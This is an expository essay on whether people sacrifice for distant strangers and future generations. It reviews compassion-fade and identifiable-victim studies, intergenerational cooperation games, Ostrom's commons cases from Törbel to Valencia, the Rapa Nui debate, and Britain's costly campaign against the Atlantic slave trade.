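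In a further experiment, 107 students considered one, two and eight children, and gave 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 crowns. Sensors on the cheek muscle used for smiling recorded less activity as the number of children rose. Västfjäll and colleagues infer that donors lose a warm feeling as the numbers grow, rather than turning away in distress. The decline also depended on how people pictured the group. Students said they would give 20 crowns to eight unrelated children, but 32 crowns, as much as to a single child, when one photograph showed the same eight together as a family. Each group had only about 26 students, and the money was again imaginary.

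Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine a train leaking poisonous gas. Under one emergency plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal chances. Under the other, either 150 people or nobody would die, and about half the students chose it. When the better outcome of that plan was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, only 34% chose it. Västfjäll and colleagues see this as reluctance to sacrifice an identified person. But many students had liked the riskier plan because it offered a chance that nobody would die, and adding the engineer removed that chance.

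Compassion fade does not affect everyone equally. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also reports it for environmental causes, but only among non-environmentalists. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found that people gave similar amounts to one victim and to a group after a task that brought collectivist values to mind.

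A related claim, known as the identifiable victim effect, is that people give more to a particular person than to anonymous or statistical victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) ran the best-known test in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people $5 for a short survey and then asked for a donation. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, people gave $2.38 to an identified victim and $1.14 to statistical victims. Those who saw both the identified victim and the statistics gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have reduced donations. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, concluded that the effect largely disappears when there is more than one victim.

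Neither result has held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no effect. FORRT, an academic register of replications, lists the attempt as a failure in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. Whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in donations, or 0.3% at the highest estimate. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. In the original, which had 120 participants, the interaction between being identified and being alone explained about 6% of the variation in what they would give. In the replication, which analysed 1,835 Americans, it explained none. Whether the children were American or Russian made no difference either.

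Pooled results also suggest that identifying a victim has little effect on how much people help. Majumder and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 results that found a correlation of 0.05 between the two. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002. A critic on the statistics blog Replication Index objects in *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* that this method can pull real effects towards zero. The objection is fair, but the three largest studies in the pool had found almost no effect before the correction, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

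Even if sympathy does not shrink as the number of people in need rises, as the failed replications suggest, it may hardly grow either. Majumder and colleagues told participants that a drug costing $500,000 would save either one sick child or eight. A dollar would do eight times as much good in the second case, yet people offered no more. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, recounts a finding that separate groups of people offered virtually the same amount for one needy child as for twenty. When the same people considered both, they offered more for the twenty. So people do care about numbers when they have to compare them. A health ministry routinely makes that comparison when choosing between two programmes, but a person opening a charity's letter does not.

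### A pool of one hundred units

Future people raise a different difficulty because they cannot return a favour. Martin Nowak, a mathematician and biologist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that researchers knew a great deal about cooperation among friends and colleagues but much less about cooperation with future generations. To study cooperation across generations, Hauser, Rand, Nowak and colleagues invented the intergenerational goods game, which they describe in *Cooperating with the future* (2014).

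Five players, who stand for one generation, share a pool of 100 units that they can exchange for money. Each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players, so the fair share is 10 each. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow. A player who cares only about their own earnings should take 20, since restraint helps only later groups.

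Suppose four players take 10 and one takes 20. The total is 60, so the next group finds an empty pool, although four of the five players behaved well. Hauser and colleagues then changed the rule so that each player proposed an amount for everybody, and all five received the median proposal, the middle one when ranked by size. If the same five players propose 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, everyone receives 10 and the pool survives.

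| What the five players want | Total if each takes it | Median proposal | Total after a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 20 | 60: pool lost | 10 | 50: pool saved |
| 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 70: pool lost | 10 | 50: pool saved |
| 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 80: pool lost | 20 | 100: pool lost |

With free choice, 68% of players took 10 or less. Only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. With voting, all 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

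Arithmetic accounts for most of the difference. Suppose 68% of people want exactly 10 units, the rest want 20, and groups of five are formed at random. When everyone takes freely, the pool survives only if all five want 10, which happens about 15% of the time. With a vote, it survives if at least three of the five want 10, which happens about 81% of the time, even though people's preferences are the same. This is the mechanism of Condorcet's theorem. It benefits future people here because most voters want to leave enough for them, whereas a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool.

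Players also asked for less under voting, with the share requesting 10 or less rising from 68% to 88%. Hauser and colleagues think many people are conditional cooperators, who will hold back if others do but not if they expect someone else to empty the pool anyway. A binding vote removes that fear. A post about the study on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, left open whether the rule had made more people feel responsible for the future or had only given confidence to those who already did.

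Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, tested voting with 415 online players. They asked the players to guess what the others would do, to separate the effect of voting on expectations from its other effects. Voting raised cooperation by more than the arithmetic of the median and the change in expectations could explain. They also told some players only that the threshold for the pool's collapse lay somewhere between 30 and 50 units. Voting still saved the pool, which matters because nobody knows exactly where the climate's thresholds lie.

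Voting protects the pool only if the result binds everyone. In another version of the original game, three players voted and had to accept the result, while the other two took what they liked. If the three voters take 10 each, the other two can take only 20 between them without ruining the pool, so one greedy player is usually enough to ruin it. Hauser and colleagues simulated 10,000 pools using their players' decisions. After 15 generations, 1.5% of the pools survived under partial voting and 84% under full voting. The researchers compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited the emissions of only some countries.

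Players' concern for later groups also became less reliable as they had to give up more to act on it. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the safe limit from 50 units to 40 and then 30, voting groups became about 15 percentage points less likely to save their pool at each step.

Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and corruption. Such a comparison cannot show that democracy was the cause. The median vote also differs greatly from a parliament, where citizens choose representatives to decide for them, and Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which that arrangement reduced cooperation.

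### Fines among contemporaries

No world government exists to enforce a binding vote, so Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tried a method that needs no central authority. They brought 420 students at two German universities into the laboratory, 12 at a time, and divided each session into four successive groups of three. Each member of the first group received €10. If the three gave up at least €15 between them, the next group received money too; otherwise the game ended. In some sessions, players could see what the others in their group had given and pay €1 to reduce another player's earnings by €3.

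Without fines, the results closely matched those of the online game. Again 68% of players gave their fair share or more, and 21% gave nothing. The game reached a second group in 29% of sessions, a third in 12% and the last in none. With fines, it reached those groups in 56%, 28% and 17% of sessions. The share of possible later groups that received anything rose from 14% to 33%.

With fines, the share of people who gave at least €5 rose only from 68% to 79%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But a group usually needs all three members to contribute. If they acted independently, all three would do so about 31% of the time at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one, so changing a few people's behaviour can help many more groups succeed.

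Over 90% of those who imposed fines said they did so out of fairness to later groups, although the free riders had cost them nothing. This is good evidence that people will pay to defend the interests of those who come after them, but weaker evidence that fines are a remedy. Most sequences still failed, and the cost of the fines offset the gain, so participants did not earn significantly more overall.

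### Whose descendants

In these games the next generation consists of unspecified strangers. Real future people will belong to countries, and Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, tested whether group membership matters. They asked 1,393 people online to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and sorted them into two groups by their preferences. Each person then chose between 3,600 and 2,700 points, knowing that the larger sum would cut a later participant's possible earnings by 900. When the later participant belonged to their own group, 58% took the smaller sum, compared with 49% when they knew nothing about that participant and 41% when that participant belonged to the other group.

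Imada and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,781 people in Japan, in which the later participant was Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality. The shares were 54%, 27% and 42%, respectively. This time nobody was paid for their choices. In both studies, people said they felt more responsible for later members of their own group, and this partly explained why they gave up more for them.

So parochial altruism extends to future people, as Persson and Savulescu would expect. However, a taste in paintings was enough to create a group boundary within minutes, which suggests that people readily draw such boundaries but that evolution has not fixed where they fall. And with real money at stake, four in ten people still made a sacrifice for the other side.

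Imada and colleagues suggest that campaigns about faraway victims of climate change, such as people in the Pacific island state of Tuvalu, may backfire, and that appeals to the future of one's own country may work better. This advice goes beyond their evidence, because they did not test any campaign or offer participants a future shared by everyone. A government that followed it might also find it harder to persuade voters to pay for emissions cuts that mostly help foreigners.

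Appeals to people's wish to be remembered look less promising. In *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, Zha, Li and Zhang (2026) asked 505 people in China how much they wanted to leave something good behind, then invited them to donate part of a 10-yuan fee to an environmental cause described in terms of future generations. The correlation between this wish and giving was 0.28, so the wish accounted for about 8% of the variance in giving.

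### Speaking for people to come

Some researchers have asked a participant to represent future people in experiments. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) traces this method to Kamijo and colleagues, who had groups of three students choose between more money for themselves and a fairer deal for the groups that would follow. In some groups, one member argued for later generations as an "imaginary future person", and those groups chose the fairer deal more often. The role resembles, on a very small scale, that of the Welsh commissioner for future generations.

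When Shahrier and colleagues tried the same method with members of the general public in Bangladesh, appointing one group member to represent the next generation made no useful difference. They then asked every member to take that role. Each participant first imagined belonging to the next group and stated what she would want the present group to do, then returned to her own position and decided. This procedure, which they call "future ahead and back", improved the groups' choices.

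Shahen and colleagues tested this procedure on individuals. Each of 97 participants faced 36 situations that differed in how much damage the selfish option would do and in how earlier generations had behaved. People who decided in the ordinary way chose the sustainable option 34% of the time, and people who first took the next generation's side chose it 45% of the time. The procedure helped most where resources were closest to running out. Among participants who had kept most of the money for themselves in a separate test of generosity, it raised the share of sustainable choices from 20% to 39%.

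The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Treating every choice as separate evidence gives a highly statistically significant result, but each person made 36 choices, and these are not independent. When Shahen and colleagues compared people instead of choices, the difference was not significant at the conventional threshold. However, the group that used the procedure happened to have fewer generous people, which should have hidden some of its effect. The procedure most likely helps a little, but most choices remained selfish.

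### A selfish minority, or most people

Hauser and colleagues concluded that a minority of selfish players depletes the pool, and Lohse and Waichman's results with students support this. In Singapore, however, most players took more than their fair share. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave 430 students a very similar game in groups of five. Only 36% took a fair share. Among students with an even chance of inheriting the pool themselves, the figure was 46%. When the game ran over five rounds and players could see how much their group had already taken, 8% kept to the fair share. All the groups except one took too much.

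Voting might not have helped these students. If each had voted for the amount they actually took, a fair share would have won a majority in about 25% of randomly chosen groups, or 43% when the students had a stake in the future. A vote might have reassured some students and changed their choices, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

The stakes do not explain the difference, since a player in Singapore could take at most ten Singapore dollars, less than the ten euros that Lohse and Waichman's students had to divide. The penalty for overuse may explain some of it. In the earlier games, a group that took too much left its successors nothing, while in Singapore an overused pool still refilled to 70% of its former size. People may be more willing to leave their successors somewhat poorer than to ruin them. If so, the result is discouraging, because most slow harms do their damage gradually.

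Who bears the cost also seems to matter. Inoue, Mifune and Saijo point out in *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost* (2023) that about 70% of people leave enough for the next group when the sacrifice is their own, but only about 30% of groups do so when they must decide together and every member pays. Suspecting that people who spend their companions' money on the future get a bad reputation, Inoue and colleagues asked over 1,200 people in Japan to judge an imaginary leader. The leader who chose the future was rated better than the one who chose the group's own profit. The raters gave up nothing themselves, though, which may be why groups admire such a choice more often than they make it.

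In nearly every version of these experiments, a substantial share of people gave something up for strangers who would come later and could not repay them. This is enough to reject the view that hardly anyone will do so, but it does not establish that bad rules explain the remaining failures. A good rule can turn frequent failure into almost certain success when two thirds of people are willing to make the sacrifice, but when only one third are willing, the same rule lets the unwilling majority decide.

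The sums were tiny. In Balmford and colleagues' game, players could earn at most $1 beyond a small fee, and Lohse and Waichman's students went home with €7.23 on average. Balmford and colleagues cite research suggesting that stake size makes little difference, but Shahen and colleagues cite a review of games in which one person divides money with another, where larger stakes made people less generous. Even if that review is wrong, nobody in these games faced anything like a lost job or a much higher heating bill.

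The experiments also put little time between generations. In the German sessions, the last generation waited while the first one decided, and each session took at most 40 minutes. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* (Baumgartner, Guizar Rosales and Knoch, 2023) used a longer gap than most, but its next generation was four people who would come to the laboratory about a week later. A bias towards the near future might hardly show over a week, and a fellow student is easier to imagine than someone born in 2150. The games are a fair test of whether people will help others who cannot repay them, but they provide little evidence about whether concern survives a century's delay.

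Experimenters also supplied the rules, so players did not have to agree to hold a vote, persuade the greediest among them to join or pay anyone to enforce the result. Outside the laboratory, people who share a resource have to do all this themselves, often while some of them are profiting from the lack of rules.

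## Shared land, water and islands before the modern state

Many communities wrote such rules for themselves centuries ago. In *Governing the commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals that their users had run for 100 to 1,000 years, through wars, droughts and epidemics. Hardin had written that freedom in a commons brings ruin, and Ostrom found that the users of lasting commons had allowed each other very little freedom.

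In Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, families owned their fields privately but shared the high summer pastures. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. This would have stopped Hardin's herdsman, since each extra cow needed extra hay from his own meadows. The rule was also easy to enforce, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many cows it sent, so the cows had to be counted anyway. The official who fined offenders kept half the money. Outsiders who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the pasture, and for centuries late marriage, celibacy and emigration also limited the number of people with a claim to it. Törbel was not unusual. The social anthropologist Tobias Haller and his co-authors report that organisations of Swiss commoners have managed alpine pastures and forests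 for several centuries.

Japanese villages held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. The political scientist Margaret McKean, on whose research Ostrom drew, found no commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. Rights belonged to households, which could not split without the village's permission, so a family gained nothing from the commons by growing. In most of the villages she studied, mounted patrols looked for intruders, and people considered it proper for a patrolman to demand cash and sake from anyone he caught.

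### The water of Valencia

The farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry eastern coast, left the fullest record of how such rules worked. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers from two local canals met in a monastery to approve rules on who could take water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay. Some of the customs were already more than two centuries old.

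The right to water belongs to the land. Fields irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 receive water in proportion to their size, some others receive it only when it is plentiful, and the rest receive none. In an ordinary dry season, the water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer opens his gate when the water reaches him and takes whatever his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, and the canal's officers decide how long each gate stays open.

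Every two or three years, the farmers on each canal meet to elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must himself farm land on that canal. They can also revise their rules. The syndic hires guards and can fine offenders, but anyone may challenge his decisions. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. They question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the verdict.

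Books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Most fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, while the books record about 200 thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have passed up about 97% of their chances to steal.

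The farmers policed themselves, which many theorists would not have expected. Punishing a cheat takes time and loses the punisher goodwill while everyone shares the benefit, so punishment is itself a collective action problem. Lohse and Waichman's students, for example, had to pay for every fine they imposed. In Valencia, the rules removed most of this burden, because the farmer next in line was already standing by the canal and had a strong reason to notice if his neighbour's gate stayed open too long. In Castellón, whoever made a successful accusation also received a third of the fine.

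By watching the canal, a farmer also learned whether his neighbours kept the rules, which he needed to know before deciding whether to keep them himself. Ostrom thinks users of these commons promised to obey, except in dire emergencies, as long as the others did too, much like the conditional cooperators whom Hauser and colleagues believed they saw in their games. This conditional promise also explains the small fines. A few pennies and some embarrassment reminded an honest farmer of the rule, whereas a heavy fine would have antagonised a man trying to save his crop.

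Rewards and punishments do not fully explain why people protect shared resources. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was stealing wood from the common forest at night. Inspectors who saw them said nothing, out of sympathy. The villagers took wood only out of desperation and tried to limit the damage, and the forest survived. For a while they held back with almost no enforcement, which suggests that they cared about the forest or their neighbours and did not merely fear the fines.

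### Eight principles and their record

The detailed rules differed so much from place to place that they could not explain why all these commons lasted. Ostrom instead looked for features they had in common and proposed eight design principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them as successes or failures where the evidence allowed. They split three of the principles in two:

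| Ostrom's principle | Successful cases that followed it | Failed cases that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to what each user contributes | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
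| 4. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties that start small and increase | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Larger systems work in several layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

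Every principle was more common among the successes. The gap was among the largest for monitors who answer to the users, and smallest for government tolerance and layered organisation. Most of the criticism that Cox and colleagues found was theoretical, but some came from fieldwork. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, negotiate access to overlapping zones as the need arises, so firm boundaries would not suit them.

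A table like this cannot prove that the principles cause success. One study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once the forest was already in trouble. Researchers also disagree about what success means. Barnett notes in *Defining Success in the Commons* (2020) that an arrangement can work for some users and not others, or protect the resource while leaving people worse off.

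*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the cases under a stricter test, counting a commons as a success only if it had avoided both serious conflict and ecological decline. Successful cases followed 8.7 of the 11 principles on average, and failures followed 4.3. Only 27 cases had complete information, but the pattern fits Ostrom's reasoning, since fines do little if nobody is monitoring, and people soon stop monitoring a resource that outsiders can empty.

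Copying the list may not be enough either, because groups may also need time to learn from their mistakes, as Valencia's farmers had over centuries. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, had 288 students share a simulated resource for real money. In some groups, members could at first fine each other but not talk, and they used the fines badly. These groups built better systems and cooperated more when the researchers then prompted them to discuss whether and why to punish. Without that prompting, groups kept their early misunderstandings.

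### Too many nets at Mawelle

The fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka shows that a commons with good rules can still fail. Its fishermen hauled half-mile-long nets onto a beach with room for only two nets at a time. They took turns in an elaborate order that gave every net a chance at the best hours and the best spot. An anthropologist who spent two years there saw no dispute about the order, but the village had too many nets.

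Suppose there are 20 nets, each divided into eight shares, so that one share earns 1/160 of the catch. If two brothers inherit a share and split it, each receives 1/320. If one brother keeps the inherited share and the other helps build a new net in return for a share in it, there are 168 shares and each brother receives 1/168, almost twice as much. The new net adds few fish to the total catch, so every other existing shareholder loses about 5%, much as adding cattle to Hardin's pasture benefits the owner at the other herders' expense.

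The village's population grew by 70% between 1901 and 1931. A 1933 law capped the number of nets at the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. Many fishermen petitioned for a limit, and in 1946 they got one. But in the 1960s, two leaders of rival village factions used their political connections to register 24 more nets. The other fishermen tried to keep these out by restarting the rota before the new nets' turn came, which led to a brawl at sea in 1966 and the arrival of armed police. The government then added all 24 to the rota. By 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year.

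The fishermen at Mawelle knew what was happening, so ignorance does not explain the failure. Ostrom mainly blames the government, which took away the village's power to limit entry and then granted exceptions in return for votes. Her account is fair but incomplete, because part of the early pressure came from families providing for their own sons. The newcomers who profited from extra nets also had better access to politicians than the many fishermen who lost income, so Mawelle had a distribution problem as well as an incentive problem.

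### Rapa Nui

Ostrom chose her long-lived commons because they had lasted. For years the best-known example of failure was Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, a small, very remote Pacific island. The American geographer Jared Diamond presented it in *Collapse* (2005) as a warning to the whole planet, since the islanders, like humanity, had nowhere else to go.

In Diamond's account, Polynesian settlers found Rapa Nui covered in forest, including giant palms. Their numbers grew to perhaps 15,000 or more, and rival clans competed to raise ever larger stone statues, which they moved with timber and rope. The islanders felled trees for the statues, canoes, fuel and farmland until hardly any remained by the seventeenth century. Without large canoes they could no longer fish in deep water, and without tree cover the soil eroded. Famine, civil war and cannibalism followed, and the population crashed before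 the first Europeans landed in 1722. Diamond did not think the islanders were unusually foolish. In a comparison of Pacific islands with the archaeologist Barry Rolett, he found that Rapa Nui's dry, cool and isolated setting made it one of the easiest to deforest.

The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo dispute most of this. Their radiocarbon dates, published in 2006, put the settlement at about 1200, several centuries later than Diamond's date, leaving less time for a huge population to grow and collapse. They argue that rats which arrived with the settlers ate the palm nuts and stopped the forest from regrowing. They have shown that a small team with ropes can "walk" a statue upright, without log rollers. In 2024 Lipo and other researchers used satellite images to measure the island's rock gardens, where farmers spread stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. The gardens covered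 less than one square kilometre, far less than earlier estimates. From this the researchers estimated a population of about 3,000, close to what early European visitors reported.

Other archaeologists think Hunt and Lipo understate the islanders' role in the loss of the forest. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork found burnt palm stumps and signs that fire had cleared large areas, and few of the nuts they examined had rat tooth marks. Most likely, people cleared the forest and rats made it harder to grow back. If the lost palm resembled the Chilean wine palm, as botanists believe, it probably took decades to bear fruit, so the people who felled a grove would seldom have lived to see a replacement bear fruit.

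In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (*Nature*, 2024), Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 Rapa Nui islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950, using remains in a Paris museum. When a population shrinks sharply, its descendants have more recent common ancestors and so share longer identical stretches of DNA. The 15 genomes did not show the pattern that a severe crash in the 1600s would have left. They fitted a small founding group that grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and the epidemics that followed nearly wiped out the islanders.

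This is strong evidence against a sudden catastrophe, but the genetic method could miss a modest or gradual decline. It cannot settle whether 3,000 or 6,000 people lived on the island, because it measures *effective* population size, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic pattern, which is usually well below the number of people alive. It also does not show when the trees disappeared or who destroyed them.

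Rapa Nui lost its forest, whatever happened to its population. The island therefore no longer supports the claim that people who ruin a resource then destroy themselves, but it may well support the weaker claim that people will use up a resource that grows back too slowly for anyone to see it recover. Later islanders adapted with rock gardens and shore fishing, but had to live without the timber their ancestors had used.

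### From a canal to a planet

Ostrom's farmers and herdsmen had advantages that eight billion people do not. They could see each other's cows and gates, and they could keep outsiders away, whereas nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Commons*, stress that such people also meet repeatedly in many parts of daily life, so anyone who cheats at the canal risks his reputation everywhere else. Ostrom adds that they expected their children and grandchildren to inherit the land. Their restraint therefore served future generations, but mostly those of their own families.

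These successes therefore involved little of the concern for strangers that Persson and Savulescu think humanity lacks. Törbel protected its pasture partly by refusing to share it with outsiders. Imada and colleagues found that people give up more for future members of their own group. That preference helps sustain a village commons, but it does not help when the people who will suffer live on another continent.

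Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, checked the principles against five large cases: Indonesia's forests, Australia's Great Barrier Reef, pollution of the Rhine, Atlantic bluefin tuna and the ozone layer. Clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties, local fit and ways to settle disputes still seemed to matter. Monitors' accountability to users did not seem to matter, although it had been one of the best predictors of success in the smaller cases. Scientists and campaigning organisations seemed to play key roles instead. The tuna commission failed largely because it could not make its member states respect catch limits. The researchers already knew the five cases well, and five are too few to test the principles, so they offer their results as hypotheses.

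Ostrom's answer to the problem of scale was her eighth principle, building institutions in layers. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation societies share one dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys at least once a year. Each society runs its own canals and finances, and a joint board decides when to rebuild the dam. In 1980 the members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous work, and they turned up for about 94% of it. In California, water users in several groundwater basins near Los Angeles negotiated limits basin by basin, while in the Mojave Desert a single agency tried to settle water rights for a vast region at once, and its lawsuit stalled in 1974 amid bitter local politics.

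Ostrom later applied this thinking to global problems. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four co-authors listed reasons why lessons from villages might not transfer. They warned that change is now faster and that a treaty binds only the countries that agree to it. They also cited the number and diversity of the people involved and the lack of a second planet to experiment on, reasons familiar from Jagers and colleagues and from Waring and colleagues.

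Ten years later, in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom argued against waiting for a single world treaty. Cities, regions and countries could act immediately, partly because cutting emissions also brings them cleaner air and lower fuel bills, and they could learn from each other's mistakes. Researchers call this polycentric governance, meaning many overlapping centres of decision that adjust to one another. Ostrom acknowledged that factories might move to places with weaker rules and that some governments would still free ride, and she thought global agreements would also be needed. A systematic review by Baldwin, McGinnis and Kellner has since linked polycentric governance to both good and bad outcomes.

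## Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, 1807 to 1867

Valencia's farmers restrained themselves for the sake of neighbours and heirs, whereas Britain acted for strangers thousands of miles away. It gave up a flourishing slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years pressing other countries to do the same. Unlike a long-term threat, the trade did immediate harm to people already alive. But several countries caused that harm together, and any country that withdrew left its profits to the rest. The campaign therefore tests whether a society will accept large losses for outsiders, which Persson and Savulescu doubt.

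### From abolition to gunboats

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, according to the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). In 1806 Parliament banned the supply of captives to colonies recently taken from France, and in 1807 it banned the whole British trade. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow, and they expected planters who could no longer buy replacements to treat the people they held less brutally. Neither happened, so from 1823 the abolitionists campaigned against slavery itself.

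In 1833 Parliament passed an emancipation act that began freeing more than 800,000 people, as the economist Alex Tabarrok recounts in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The act gave their owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's GDP, and the enslaved nothing. It also required them to keep working without pay as "apprentices" for up to seven years, and abolitionists had to petition again to end this in 1838. Researchers at University College London have traced compensation awards to 46,000 owners, according to a case study for REF, Britain's official assessment of university research.

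Most abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person, and working-class radicals objected to enriching planters out of their own taxes. Compensation passed mainly because upper-class members of Parliament feared setting any precedent against private property. By 1833 the planters and their allies had only 12 to 19 firm votes in the Commons, too few to block emancipation alone, but they could still secure generous compensation. In the United States, where slave owners were far richer and more powerful, slavery ended only through civil war. The moral arguments were much the same in both countries, so the comparison favours the distribution explanation, in which the outcome depends on how powerful the losers are.

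In peacetime the Royal Navy had no legal right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so Britain sought treaties that let each country's warships search the other's vessels. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end the trade, but none had accepted workable terms. The early search treaties allowed a ship to be seized only if it had captives on board, so a trader could wait off the African coast with shackles, water casks and slave decks in plain view, then take captives aboard once the patrol had gone. When one country tightened its rules, traders hoisted another country's flag, often the American one. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, votes that bound only some players failed for a similar reason, because a couple of players outside the agreement could empty the pool.

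Britain then tried to end other countries' slave trading with payments and force. By 1853 it had paid Spain more than £1.1 million and Portugal almost £2.9 million. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 the Aberdeen Act did the same for Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil passed an effective ban that September. The United States accepted mutual search in 1862, and Cuba, the last large market, banned imports in 1867.

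### Profits forgone

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year, on average, for sixty years. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Their estimate has eight parts:

| Source of loss | Kind of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | Public spending | 0.05% |
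| Compensation to slave owners | Public spending | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | Lost taxes | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including supplies to traders | Trade given up | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | Trade given up | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | Trade given up | 0.54% |
| Carrying sugar | Trade given up | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | Higher prices | 0.24% |

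These figures add up to 1.95%. The published total excludes the row for West African exports, perhaps because that row overlaps with the supplies sold to slave traders.

The patrols, courts and diplomacy account for less than a thirtieth of the total cost of 1.78% of national income a year. With the compensation added, the government paid out 0.14% a year, a smaller share than rich countries later gave in foreign aid. The historian Alan Lester complains that campaigners for a naval memorial in Portsmouth have presented the whole 1.78% as the cost of the West Africa Squadron, the ships that patrolled the African coast.

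Most of the remaining cost was income that Britain would have earned from slavery if it had carried on. These forgone profits should not count towards the credit Britain deserves, because giving up income from wrongdoing earns no credit. Lester adds that Britons had profited from the trade for some 200 years. He cites the historian David Eltis, who found that between 1816 and 1862 Britain spent almost as much on suppression as it had earned from the trade in the same number of years before 1807. But the earlier profits had been a larger share of a smaller national income.

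Losses of unjust income should count if the question is whether people will accept losses to stop doing harm. People who live on unjust income find it as painful to lose as honest income, and will fight as hard to keep it. Somebody makes a living from nearly every large harm, so a society that could give up only harmless pleasures could stop few harms.

Even so, the 0.55% for the slave trade probably overstates the sacrifice. Merchants who left the trade could have recovered part of the loss by putting their ships and money to other uses. They had also fought abolition and lost the vote, so their losses were not a voluntary sacrifice.

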